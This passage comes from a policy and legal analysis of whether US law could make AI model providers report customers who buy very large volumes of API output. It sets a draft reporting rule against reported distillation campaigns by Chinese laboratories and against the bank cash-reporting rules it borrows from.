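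The wording closely follows Mell and Grance's definition of infrastructure as a service. The drafters did not also borrow Mell and Grance's definition of software as a service, presumably because they meant to exclude finished applications.

API access is still arguably covered. The definition includes "managed" products, where the provider handles some of the configuration or maintenance. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also read the definition as including every service in which the customer doesn't control the hardware but pays a third party for access to it. It gave content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution as examples. Customers can't install an operating system on a domain name resolver, so if a resolver counts, it seems odd to exclude a hosted model, which does far more computing for its customers.

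The argument against inclusion is stronger. "Managed" describes who maintains the system, not who picks the software. The bureau's broad reading would also cover webmail and online tax software, which can't have been the intention. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court told judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only when the rule is genuinely ambiguous, so a court might not give the introduction much weight.

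Some commenters asked for a narrow reading in 2021, but the bureau left the question open, replying only that the proposal reflected its consideration of all relevant comments.

Hosted fine-tuning is harder to classify. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of its model on them. The resulting model isn't predefined, since it didn't exist before the customer ordered it. However, the customer supplies only data, and the provider's own software does the training. If fine-tuning did count as IaaS, the training report in § 7.308 could apply too, because the proposal's definition of training is broad enough to include it.

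Hosted agents that run code fit the definition better. Several model companies offer a small virtual computer on which the model can write and run programs and store files. A customer who can upload a script and have the agent run it is deploying software that the provider didn't choose. On a plain reading, that meets both conditions, even if the customer doesn't control the operating system (the definition says only that customers "typically" do). But this would be a strange way to identify bulk buyers, because a programmer who switched on the code tool would have to prove their identity, while a distiller who wanted a billion tokens of plain text could avoid the check by leaving the tool off.

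The definition would also treat sellers of the same model differently. A foreign company that rents servers from Amazon would have to pass Amazon's identity check, so Amazon would know the company's name when it used Claude through the same account. If the company bought access to Claude directly from Anthropic, the rule would probably require no check.

### Emergency powers

The definition comes from Executive Order 13984, which a president can amend fairly easily. The limits of IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the order, matter more.

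IEEPA lets a president restrict transactions that involve foreign interests and require people to keep records of them and report them to the government. A new order could therefore require US model companies to report large sales of output to foreign customers, or to US companies buying on a foreigner's behalf. It couldn't easily require reports on purely American customers, although providers would have to check which customers were American, as under the 2024 proposal.

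The order would also need a declared emergency that covers bulk generation. The emergency behind Executive Order 13984 concerns cyberattacks. Opening an account with a stolen API key probably qualifies. Paying for a billion tokens under a true name and training on them breaks the seller's terms, but it's much less clear that it compromises a computer system. A president could avoid this problem by declaring a new emergency over distillation, as CNAS recommends.

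The strongest objection is IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. Congress barred presidents from using the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information in any format, paid or free. The listed examples include publications, films and news wire feeds. A model's answers to a foreign customer are text sent abroad, so a model company would have a good argument that the exemption covers them. In 2020, two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because the restrictions probably violated this exemption.

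The government could reply that the exemption covers only works that already exist when the parties make their deal, which is how the Treasury has long read it. A model generates its answers on request, so this reading would leave nearly all API output outside the exemption. But the reading comes from the Treasury's regulations, not the statute, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. The government could also argue that counting tokens doesn't restrict anyone's access to information. That is reasonable, but a duty to name the buyer is arguably indirect regulation, especially if it deters some buyers.

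A requirement to report only names and token counts would probably stand a better chance in court than a ban or a licensing system. It would still face a lawsuit, and the outcome is hard to predict.

### Export-control law

When a user in Shanghai queries a model in Virginia, the chips and weights stay in Virginia and only the answer leaves. The sale is therefore an export only if the answer counts as an "item" (goods, software or technology).

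Most AI-generated answers probably aren't "technology" under the EAR, which define it as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. That doesn't describe a poem or a translated catalog. A generated program is harder to exclude, because software is an item regardless of who or what wrote it. When BIS said earlier that remote use of software is not an export, it assumed that the customer received no code. BIS was presumably thinking of the code of the program being used, but a coding model also sends customers the code it generates.

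The license requirement for companies on the Entity List generally extends even to ordinary software that needs no license for other buyers. If BIS decided that AI-generated code counts as such software, an American provider would need a license to write programs for a listed Chinese laboratory. BIS could also demand records of those sales, since the 2018 Export Control Reform Act lets it obtain information from people subject to the act.

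If BIS tried this, it wouldn't have to take public comments first, as with the November rule, and the 2018 act rules out most of the usual grounds for suing. Companies would object that BIS was reversing its position on remote services and turning millions of ordinary conversations with foreigners into exports. A report would cover only output that qualified as software or technology, so the provider would have to sort through the answers it gave customers to decide what to count. Worked solutions to mathematics problems, which are very useful to a distiller, would be among the hardest to classify.

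BIS can also regulate what Americans do to support certain foreign weapons programs and military or intelligence services, even when they export nothing. This power might cover a provider that knowingly generated text for a Chinese intelligence agency, but it would not cover a provider just because it sold to a commercial laboratory whose work might later reach the military.

### "To or for" a Chinese company

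The November 2026 remote-access rule regulates chips, but its wording might also affect API sales. As BIS summarizes it, § 744.24 concerns data centers that provide "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power "to or for" a company from a D:5 country or Macau. A provider that runs its model to answer a Chinese company's requests is arguably using computing power for that company and giving it indirect access. BIS mentions the danger of both training and running advanced models.

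An API customer has access to a model, which can only loosely be called access to computing power. BIS describes the rule's purpose as limiting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, "including through connected cloud computing", but doesn't mention hosted models in its summary. It probably would have mentioned them if it meant to cover every company that sells a chatbot from an overseas data center.

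The threshold makes the broad reading less useful anyway. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has described, averaged about 1.6 billion tokens a day. The next table compares this with the output of a data center just below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, using the earlier assumptions about speed and ignoring the computation needed to process prompts.

| Parameters used for each token | Share of top speed | Computing power for Alibaba's campaign, as a share of the threshold |
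|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10% | 5% |
| 1 trillion | 10% | 50% |
| 1 trillion | 1% | 500% |

The campaign exceeds the threshold only if the model is very large and the provider runs it inefficiently. A distiller buying a billion tokens a month would fall far below the threshold in all of these cases.

Where the model runs matters even more. Nvidia doesn't export anything when it sells chips to a data center in Virginia, so § 744.24 doesn't seem to cover a model served from there, whoever the customer is.

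BIS might get more information from the reports it already requires on license-free chip shipments to US companies' data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other newly restricted countries. It could try to add questions about large API customers to those reports, or require foreign operators to report the same information as a license condition. This would cover customers from any country, but only output generated at those sites. Companies could object that token counts have little to do with whether a chip might be diverted.

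### Surveys under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department has already used to survey AI developers, may be the easiest law to use for a one-time count. The department could ask each large model company how many customers bought more than a billion output tokens in any month, who they were, and how the company had verified their identities. It could ask about American customers as well as foreign ones, because the law doesn't depend on a foreign interest or an export.

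The Defense Production Act is less suited to continuous reporting. The Commerce Department normally uses it to survey an industry's capacity and weaknesses, and a permanent monthly list of customers would look more like policing. The September 2024 proposal would have required quarterly reports under the act, but those would have covered developers' own models and computing clusters. Critics of Executive Order 14110 had already accused President Biden of stretching a law meant for wartime supply, and demanding customers' names would stretch it further. The maximum fine for refusing is only $10,000, although a refusal can also bring up to a year in prison. The power to demand information also expires unless Congress renews it.

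A single survey would still show how many legitimate customers buy a billion tokens a month. That number matters for any future rule, because without it nobody can say whether a threshold at that level would produce 50 declarations or 50,000.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of the uncertainty about export controls by making remote access a separate category that BIS can regulate, alongside exports, reexports and transfers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would do this. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, with only Republicans opposed, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

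A narrower bill with the same name, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Whether BIS could use the law for API access would depend largely on which version is enacted.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| What the user reaches | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List |
| How | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | IaaS, as Mell and Grance define it |
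| Who the user is | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to certain countries, including China |
| What the Secretary of Commerce must find | The use "could pose" a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| When the power ends | No end date | After 10 years |

Under the House version, BIS could argue that a foreign API customer accesses an American chip, or the model itself, through the internet. A court might question whether sending a prompt counts as "access" to the hardware that processes it, but the definition is broad enough to give BIS a good chance of winning. The Senate version almost certainly excludes hosted models, because it covers only IaaS. It would also require a public report within a year that addresses, among other things, how to protect privacy and keep compliance costs low for companies seeking licenses.

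Neither version would itself create a reporting duty or require US providers to run KYC controls, although FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation, describes it as requiring those controls. BIS would have to write such a requirement under its new authority.

The House bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. In June, Representative Mike Lawler had tried to get it passed faster by adding its text to the annual defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The House passed the defense bill on July 22, according to the Office of the Speaker's *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), but it is unclear whether the House adopted Lawler's amendment. Neither version of the act is known to have become law.

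### Proposals on distillation in 2026

The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House in April, is the most detailed bill on distillation. It defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorized extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve evading access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that prohibit training on the outputs. Officials could infer that purpose from the volume and timing of the requests, their focus on particular skills, and coordination between accounts.

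The bill would give the government 180 days to identify the attackers and the "fraudulent account network providers" that sell them access, a category that covers many transfer stations. It would exempt services that only disguise a user's location to help people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression. The State Department would publish a list of attackers, and a committee of agencies would decide whether to add newly identified attackers to the Entity List, along with any affiliate in which they own at least 50 percent. The president could also freeze their assets under IEEPA.

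The part most relevant to a generation declaration is a channel through which model companies could "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially" tell the Commerce Department about attacks. This would create an office to receive reports but wouldn't require anyone to file one. Companies would also report only customers they already suspected, whereas a declaration would cover every large buyer.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, supports the bill but thinks its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service. That seems right, since a company could change what counts as an attack by editing its terms, and a foreign start-up that trained a small model on a few thousand answers could meet the same definition as Alibaba. A volume threshold would help, but the bill has none.

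The think tank also considers existing computer-fraud and trade-secret law too weak against organized extraction. One weakness is that a paying customer with a valid account has permission to use the model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to obtain information don't violate the main federal hacking law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose.

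IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0. The White House and industry were expected to object to the export bills the committee approved that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). In June, Huizenga also submitted an amendment to add the text to the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As with Lawler's amendment, it is unclear whether the House adopted it.

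The other measures are also mostly voluntary. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* examines the White House's April memo on distillation, in which the administration promises to share information with AI companies, help them develop defenses, and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memo does not require companies to report anything. In June, Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on such attacks. No federal agency is known to have proposed mandatory identity checks for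 API customers.

Congress may prefer voluntary reporting because US developers are the victims in these cases and have reasons to report them. But a voluntary system collects the least information from companies that prefer not to look for them.

Just Security's article also warns that if the government put a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List, cloud providers, API intermediaries and model platforms with commercial ties to it would have to screen their customers much more carefully. Asset freezes would go further and could create problems for American companies that have built products on the laboratory's freely available models.

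### Privacy and trade secrets

Whatever power the government used, it would have to account for the Stored Communications Act. The act probably applies to many model companies, because it covers services that process data for the public. It restricts giving customer records to the government more than giving them to private companies. To get even a customer's name and payment details, the government generally needs a subpoena, a court order, the customer's consent or some other exception.

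The 2024 proposal mostly avoided conflict with the privacy rule by leaving customers' names with the provider, whereas a monthly declaration would send them to the government automatically. Congress could write an exception into a new law. An agency relying on IEEPA or the Defense Production Act would have to either argue that those laws already override the privacy rule or have providers get each customer's consent.

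The Constitution is probably a smaller obstacle for a report that contains only names and totals. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the bank reporting rules that this approach is modeled on. However, two justices in the majority warned that significantly extending those reports could intrude on people's private affairs. Prompts can reveal much more than a cash deposit, so including samples of them in the report would make a successful constitutional challenge more likely.

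Foreign privacy law could also conflict with a declaration. BIS's 2024 argument that European law allows the data collection seems optimistic, at least for automatic reports. Under the EU's data protection law, a legal obligation can justify processing personal data, but the obligation has to come from EU or member-state law rather than US law.

Businesses would worry about secrecy too. A competitor could infer from a customer's monthly token count that the customer was about to release a product, and a full set of declarations would show each model company's best customers. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets, and both the Defense Production Act and the export-control law restrict publication of what companies submit. These protections are fairly good against deliberate disclosure, but they wouldn't stop a hacker from stealing the database. The Model Theft Act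 would bar the government from publishing model owners' confidential information without their permission, but it doesn't give their customers the same protection.

The 2024 proposal would require providers to keep customers' identity records from third parties, but would let them share threat information with other US IaaS providers and industry groups. A similar exception for model companies could let them compare suspicious accounts without sending every large customer's name to the government. Antitrust law would remain a concern. Just Security's article recommends guidance from the antitrust agencies, like their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, followed by statutory protection.

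### Providers outside the United States

Most of these powers cover only American companies. The 2024 proposal applies to "U.S. persons", so a French developer selling access to its own model from Paris would have no obligations under it, even if its customer was in Beijing. If the developer ran the model on servers rented from Amazon, Amazon would have to identify the developer but not the developer's users. The developer probably wouldn't count as a foreign reseller, because it would be selling a finished model and not infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

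American companies could benefit from the same limit, because the proposal excludes their foreign subsidiaries. Some US model developers already contract with European customers through subsidiaries in Ireland. If a declaration rule copied the exclusion, a developer could move many of its foreign sales outside the rule by having a foreign subsidiary sign the contracts. Drafters could prevent this by placing the duty on whoever runs the model, including for sales made by its subsidiaries.

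The Defense Production Act has a similar reach, since it focuses on American industry. The distillation bill protects only models owned by US persons, so it would not apply if a Chinese laboratory distilled the French model.

Export controls reach furthest because they apply to American technology in other countries' data centers. BIS could make reporting a license condition for a Malaysian company that runs a freely downloadable model for Chinese customers, even though no American company is involved in the sale. It could not impose that condition on a provider using Chinese chips. For now, this limit matters less for distillation because the models that distillers most want to copy are American and their developers are subject to US law.

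## A draft generation declaration tested against the cases

Much of a generation declaration could come from rules the US government has already written or proposed for other purposes. The table breaks the three closest examples into the five parts of a reporting rule.

| Part of the rule | Customer checks (2024 proposal) | Training report (2024 proposal) | Remote-access rule (law since November 2026) | What carries over to generation |
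|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The cloud provider, which also certifies its foreign resellers | The cloud provider, including for its foreign resellers | Nobody routinely; the exporter or data center applies for a license | The reseller duties |
| About whom | Foreign customers and their beneficial owners | The foreign customer and its ultimate beneficial owner | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau | Identity records, but no way to group one customer's accounts |
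| Trigger | Opening an account | Knowledge of a deal that could train a covered model | More than 12,000,000 TPP at one data center or several linked ones | Nothing, because none of the rules counts output |
| What it contains | A yearly certification, without customers' names | Names, payment details, size and dates of the training run | A license application | Names and payment details; the token count is new |
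| Who checks it | The Commerce Department, by assessment or audit | The Commerce Department, by follow-up questions | BIS | The yearly certification |

Banks have a rule for the grouping problem. Since 1987, they have had to add up a day's cash transactions by or for the same person, including those at different branches and cash machines, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office.

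The remote-access rule also has a grouping test, but it groups linked data centers instead of customers' accounts. Accounts can share work much as linked data centers do. Anthropic suspected that DeepSeek's accounts were "load balancing", or spreading requests among themselves to get more answers and avoid detection.

### A draft rule

No government has proposed the following rule. It is an illustration, simple enough to test with arithmetic.

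1. A company that sells access to a model through an API must report any customer that, together with its linked accounts, receives more than one billion output tokens in a calendar month. Tokens from the company's other products, such as subscriptions, count too.
2. Accounts are linked if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the same person owns, pays for or directs them.
3. The report is due 15 days after the month ends. It gives the customer's verified name and beneficial owners, the number of linked accounts, the models used, the token count and the customer's stated purpose.
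4. The company keeps the supporting records for two years and certifies once a year how it verifies customers and links accounts.

The 15 days, the two years and the yearly certification come from the 2024 proposal. Subscriptions count because Chinese companies have bought them in bulk for teams to share. Like the training report, the declaration would not stop a sale. It would cover American customers as well as foreign ones, which would probably require a new law.

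### Testing the threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure described about 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. Suppose each exchange produced 3,000 output tokens instead of the 1,000 assumed earlier, to allow for more written-out reasoning. The campaigns would then have collected 48 billion tokens, or an average of 2 million per account. At $20 per million tokens, the average account would have spent $40.

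The next table applies five possible thresholds to the average account and to each laboratory's accounts as a group, assuming that each campaign fell within one month.

| Monthly threshold | Average account (2 million) | DeepSeek as a group (450 million) | Moonshot as a group (10.2 billion) | MiniMax as a group (39 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |
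| 10 million | Missed | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| 100 million | Missed | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| 1 billion | Missed | Missed | Reported | Reported |
| 10 billion | Missed | Missed | Barely reported | Reported |

If accounts are grouped, the draft would cover two of the three campaigns. It would miss DeepSeek's, whose requests for reasoning and grading were unusually valuable. If each account is counted separately, the draft would miss all three, unless a few accounts were hundreds of times busier than the average.

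The campaigns may have lasted longer than a month. At an even pace, Moonshot's would still have exceeded a billion tokens a month if it lasted up to ten months, and MiniMax's if it lasted up to three years, so the result for those two is unlikely to change.

The assumed length of an answer matters more for DeepSeek.

| Output tokens per exchange | All 16 million exchanges | Average account | DeepSeek's campaign |
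|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.8 billion | 200,000 | 45 million |
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 670,000 | 150 million |
| 3,000 | 48 billion | 2 million | 450 million |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 6.7 million | 1.5 billion |

DeepSeek's campaign would cross the threshold at about 6,700 tokens per exchange. Long chains of reasoning could plausibly reach that length, but grades could not. The average account would need 1.5 million tokens per exchange to cross it, so counting by account would not work under any realistic assumption.

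The later campaigns were mostly large enough to report. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July 2026 would amount to 36 billion tokens in two weeks. Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges would amount to 1.2 billion, but they took place over 20 days in March and April. If half fell in each month, Xiaomi would have received 600 million tokens per month, too few to trigger a report. The draft should therefore count tokens over any 30-day period instead of by calendar month.

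Splitting a campaign between model companies is harder to fix. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies spread their requests across providers and platforms so that no single one detects them. A laboratory that took 900 million tokens a month from each of five US developers would collect 4.5 billion a month without any of them reporting it. The authority would then have no reports to combine, although the best argument for declarations was that it could add up what each provider sees. The authority would need to lower the threshold to perhaps 100 million tokens, or the providers would have to compare their large customers before deciding whom to report, as Egan and Heim suggested for cloud companies.

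### Lawful customers

Model companies publish little about how much individual customers use their models. Google told investors in October 2025 that nearly 150 cloud customers had each processed about a trillion tokens with its models in the previous 12 months. That is about 83 billion a month each, probably counting prompts as well as output. If a tenth were output, each customer would have received about 8 billion output tokens a month. Even at 2 percent, each would have received about 1.7 billion, and nearly all of them would appear in declarations.

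The number of somewhat smaller customers above a billion tokens can only be guessed. One simple assumption is that halving the threshold doubles the number of customers above it. Cash transactions are more concentrated at the low end. In a 2020 review, GAO cited an estimate that doubling the $10,000 threshold would have cut cash reports by 65 percent in 2018, so halving a $20,000 threshold would nearly triple them. The table uses both patterns and assumes five providers of Google's size.

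| Assumptions | Customers above a billion tokens, one provider | Reports a year, five providers | Reports a year with a threshold of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% output, halving doubles | 250 | 15,000 | 150,000 |
| 10% output, halving doubles | 1,250 | 75,000 | 750,000 |
| 10% output, same pattern as cash | 3,700 | 220,000 | 7 million |

OpenAI said in October 2025 that its API processed six billion tokens a minute, or about 260 trillion a month. If a tenth of those were output, at most about 26,000 customers could have received more than a billion output tokens each that month. The real number must be far lower, because the largest customers receive much more than that. These figures are more than a year old, so the current numbers are probably higher.

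If each report took an hour to review, a billion-token threshold would require between 7 and 110 full-time staff. A 100-million-token threshold could require more than 3,000. Even with the billion-token threshold, the eight Chinese laboratories that Anthropic and the US agencies have accused would be hard to find. If each appeared in one report a month, they would account for between 1 in 160 and 1 in 2,300 reports.

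Providers would also have to identify many more customers than they reported, because they can't know which new accounts will turn out to belong to a large group. Banks have the same difficulty with people who make several small cash transactions in a day. GAO found that some banks collect identifying information for every transaction, some start at a low amount such as $500, and some wait until a single transaction exceeds $10,000. A model company could start full checks at a tenth of the threshold, but under the assumptions in the table it would then check 10 to 33 times as many customers as it reported.

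Exempting well-known businesses has not worked well for banks as a way to reduce the reporting burden. Large and regional banks told GAO that they made little use of exemptions because documenting one took more time and money, and carried more legal risk, than filing the report. Many smaller institutions filed few exemptions because many of their business customers didn't qualify.

PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds and might take account of how long a bank has known a customer. A model company could similarly stop reporting a translation business after a year of steady use. But this would make old accounts more valuable to resellers, so the exemption should end when the account's owner or pattern of use changes.

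A fixed threshold would also become outdated. The Treasury set the cash threshold in 1972 and has never raised it, although GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have brought it to about $72,880 by 2023. That adjustment would have removed at least 90 percent of the reports in every year since 2014. Token use grows much faster than prices. If a typical customer's use doubled every year, one who now uses a thirty-second of a billion-token threshold would reach it in five years. The authority would have to reset the threshold at least once a year.

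### Three ways around the draft

Suppose a laboratory wants the same 48 billion tokens within a month, officially priced at $960,000, without being named in a report. The prices below are made up but reasonable, except for the transfer station's, which is Qian's figure of about 14 cents per dollar.

| Method | Cost of evasion | Added duty | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small accounts | About $50,000 | Link accounts by behavior, and carry the count over from banned accounts | Small groups with varied prompts |
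| A reseller | Negative: the tokens cost about $134,000 | Resellers report their own large customers or lose access | Transfer stations that hide what they are |
| Shell companies | About $100,000 | Customers state who will receive the output, with penalties for lying | Buyers beyond the reach of US courts |

#### Many small accounts

The laboratory needs about 50 groups of accounts rather than 24,000 unconnected accounts. The groups must seem unrelated to one another, and each can receive no more than a billion tokens. If separate payment cards, phone numbers and internet connections cost $1,000 per group, the total is $50,000, or 5 percent of the official price.

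The draft's ownership and payment links would not connect such groups, but links based on behavior might. An added clause could treat accounts as linked if they send variations on the same prompts or switch to a new model together. When a new account takes up a banned account's work, the clause should also add the banned account's count to the new one's, since distillers replace banned accounts quickly.

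Grouping by behavior will sometimes link unrelated customers. For example, two law firms that use the same contract-review software may send nearly identical prompts. Banks' experience suggests that such links would frustrate investigators as well as customers. Officials told GAO that large grouped reports can combine unrelated people and make it harder to trace money, and one bank described reports with more than 750 parties. A declaration should therefore give the reason for each link, so that an investigator can discard the weak ones.

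#### A reseller

Buying from a transfer station saves the laboratory more than $800,000, although the laboratory may get answers from a weaker model. If the model company links the station's accounts, its report will name the station or whoever lent the station their identity; otherwise, the company may not file a report.

The 2024 proposal offers a partial answer. Resellers would have to apply the same threshold to their own customers and pass the reports up to the model company. A reseller that refused would lose access within 30 days. This should work for a lawful aggregator, which wants to stay in business. A transfer station won't admit to being a reseller, so the model company would have to judge whether it is one from the mix of requests and mark the report as a suspected resale. The authority would then learn about the station but not the laboratory behind it.

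#### Shell companies

At the earlier assumption of $2,000 per shell, about 50 shells would cost $100,000, or much less if the laboratory could wait.

Asking for beneficial owners helps only if the customer tells the truth, and an agency would have no Treasury record to check a US shell company's answer against. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that FinCEN has made its exemption for US companies permanent.

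Ownership also fails to reveal a shell company that is independent of the laboratory and sells it the files. The added duty would require customers to say whether they will pass the output to another company and whether anyone will train a model on it. The 2024 proposal would have prohibited misleading statements to the Department of Commerce, "whether directly or indirectly through any other person". That seems to cover a customer who lies to a provider knowing that the provider will report the answer. The proposal also refers to the general federal law on false statements, which carries up to five years in prison.

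A laboratory could combine all three methods, for example by having several shell companies buy from different transfer stations. The added duties would still make evasion more expensive and increase the number of people who might reveal it, but they would not stop a well-funded laboratory that values the answers at much more than their price.

### What banks' reports are used for

A generation declaration is like a bank's currency transaction report, the cash report described earlier, which depends only on the amount. The detection that exposed the distillation campaigns is more like a suspicious activity report, which depends on the bank's judgment that something looks wrong.

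Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN (2026). GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's main search system to open only about 5.4 percent of the roughly 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023.

The other reports can still be useful, because investigators search them as an archive once they have a name. Nearly all agencies in GAO's survey considered the cash reports important to their work. But companies still pay to file reports that nobody reads, and GAO criticized FinCEN for having no specific measure of whether the cash reports are useful.

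Whether declarations would swamp the authority therefore depends mainly on the threshold. At a billion tokens, even the highest estimate above is about 1 percent of the number of cash reports. At 100 million, the highest estimate exceeds the number of suspicious activity reports, and the authority would be a new office without FinCEN's decades of practice. Unfortunately, the lower threshold is needed to reveal small campaigns and those split between providers.

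The strongest evidence for watching behavior comes from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 2025, 11.7 percent of their new investigations started from a report under the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN says 89.3 percent of those started from a suspicious activity report and 9.2 percent from a cash report. Cash reports therefore started about 1 percent of all new investigations, although they outnumbered suspicious activity reports by more than four to one. A suspicious activity report was about 43 times as likely as a cash report to start an investigation. The comparison is rough because some of the reports behind those investigations may date from earlier years.

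Cash reports look much better as supporting evidence. The IRS (2026) found that the main subject had a cash report in 66.8 percent of new investigations, and 89.1 percent of those investigations included at least one report that grouped several transactions. The agency also argues against raising the reporting threshold because nearly half of its new investigations involved a subject with a cash report under $20,000.

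Many ordinary businesses also have cash reports, so a match doesn't show that the report helped. Most cash reports are for amounts not far above $10,000, so small reports would be common among almost any group of subjects. Still, the high share of grouped reports is a good reason to keep the linking clause in the draft, even though the clause is hard to apply.

Volume thresholds and suspicion-based reporting can also work together. People who want to avoid a cash report may split their deposits to stay under the threshold, but the splitting itself attracts attention. About 1.3 million suspicious activity reports mentioned this practice, known as structuring, in fiscal year 2023 (FinCEN, 2024). A group of accounts that stopped at 950 million tokens every month would look similarly odd, if somebody was watching for it.

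Sharing information between providers would improve detection further, and banks again offer a precedent. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act permits registered financial institutions to exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 had registered by 2025, but FinCEN counted only about 1,690 that mentioned such an exchange in a suspicious activity report. Those reports made up about 1.4 percent of the total. The legal permission seems worth having, but it doesn't by itself make competitors share information.

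It also has to be clear. Pape (2026) reported in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that FinCEN spelled out in June what banks may share to stop scams. According to the article, the Bank Policy Institute welcomed this but wanted Congress to write the protection into law. If banks want more certainty after two decades under a sharing statute, AI companies are unlikely to feel safe with guidance alone.

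Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. The 2024 proposal would have encouraged a broader consortium that analyzed abuse without exposing customers' data and lent its tools to smaller providers. Such a group would probably find more distillation campaigns than could be found from a monthly list of large customers, because it could compare prompts and timing as well as totals. It would still need identity records, because an investigator eventually needs a person or company to question.

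The draft could also borrow the banks' second report, with a clause requiring a model company to report any group of accounts it suspects of distillation, whatever the volume. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would then qualify without reaching a billion tokens. However, companies that risk a penalty for missing a case tend to report doubtful ones too, and FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year. But only a handful of companies run the models that distillers most want to copy, so an agency could examine each company's detection methods directly instead of judging them by the number of reports it files.
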